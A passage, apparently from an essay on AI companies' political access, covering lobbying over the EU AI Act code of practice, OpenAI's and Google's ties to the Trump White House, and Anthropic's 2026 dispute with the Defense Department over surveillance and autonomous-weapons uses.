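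In Brussels, the dispute over access shifted to the AI Act's code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accused the Commission of sidelining civil society while Google pressed its concerns in a private meeting in January 2025.

Altman's access in Washington grew under Trump. On 21 January 2025, a day after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. That September Altman, Pichai and Nadella dined there with other technology executives. Altman and Google had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

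The companies' requests had changed as well. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the administration to shield AI developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Other companies and investors wanted the same thing, so the order cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz have also backed a political fund with tens of millions of dollars to promote what Birhane and colleagues call "industry-friendly policies".

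Direct access did not get Anthropic what it wanted from a government that disagreed with it. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in person, but within days Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

All this weakens the claim that access alone served safety in 2023. Altman had closer ties with the White House in 2025, yet there was less oversight. Biden and Sunak had wanted tests and commitments, and their officials used the meetings to get them. Trump at first wanted data centres and few rules, and the same executives helped with that. His administration returned to testing frontier models in 2026, once they became good enough at hacking to worry its own security officials.
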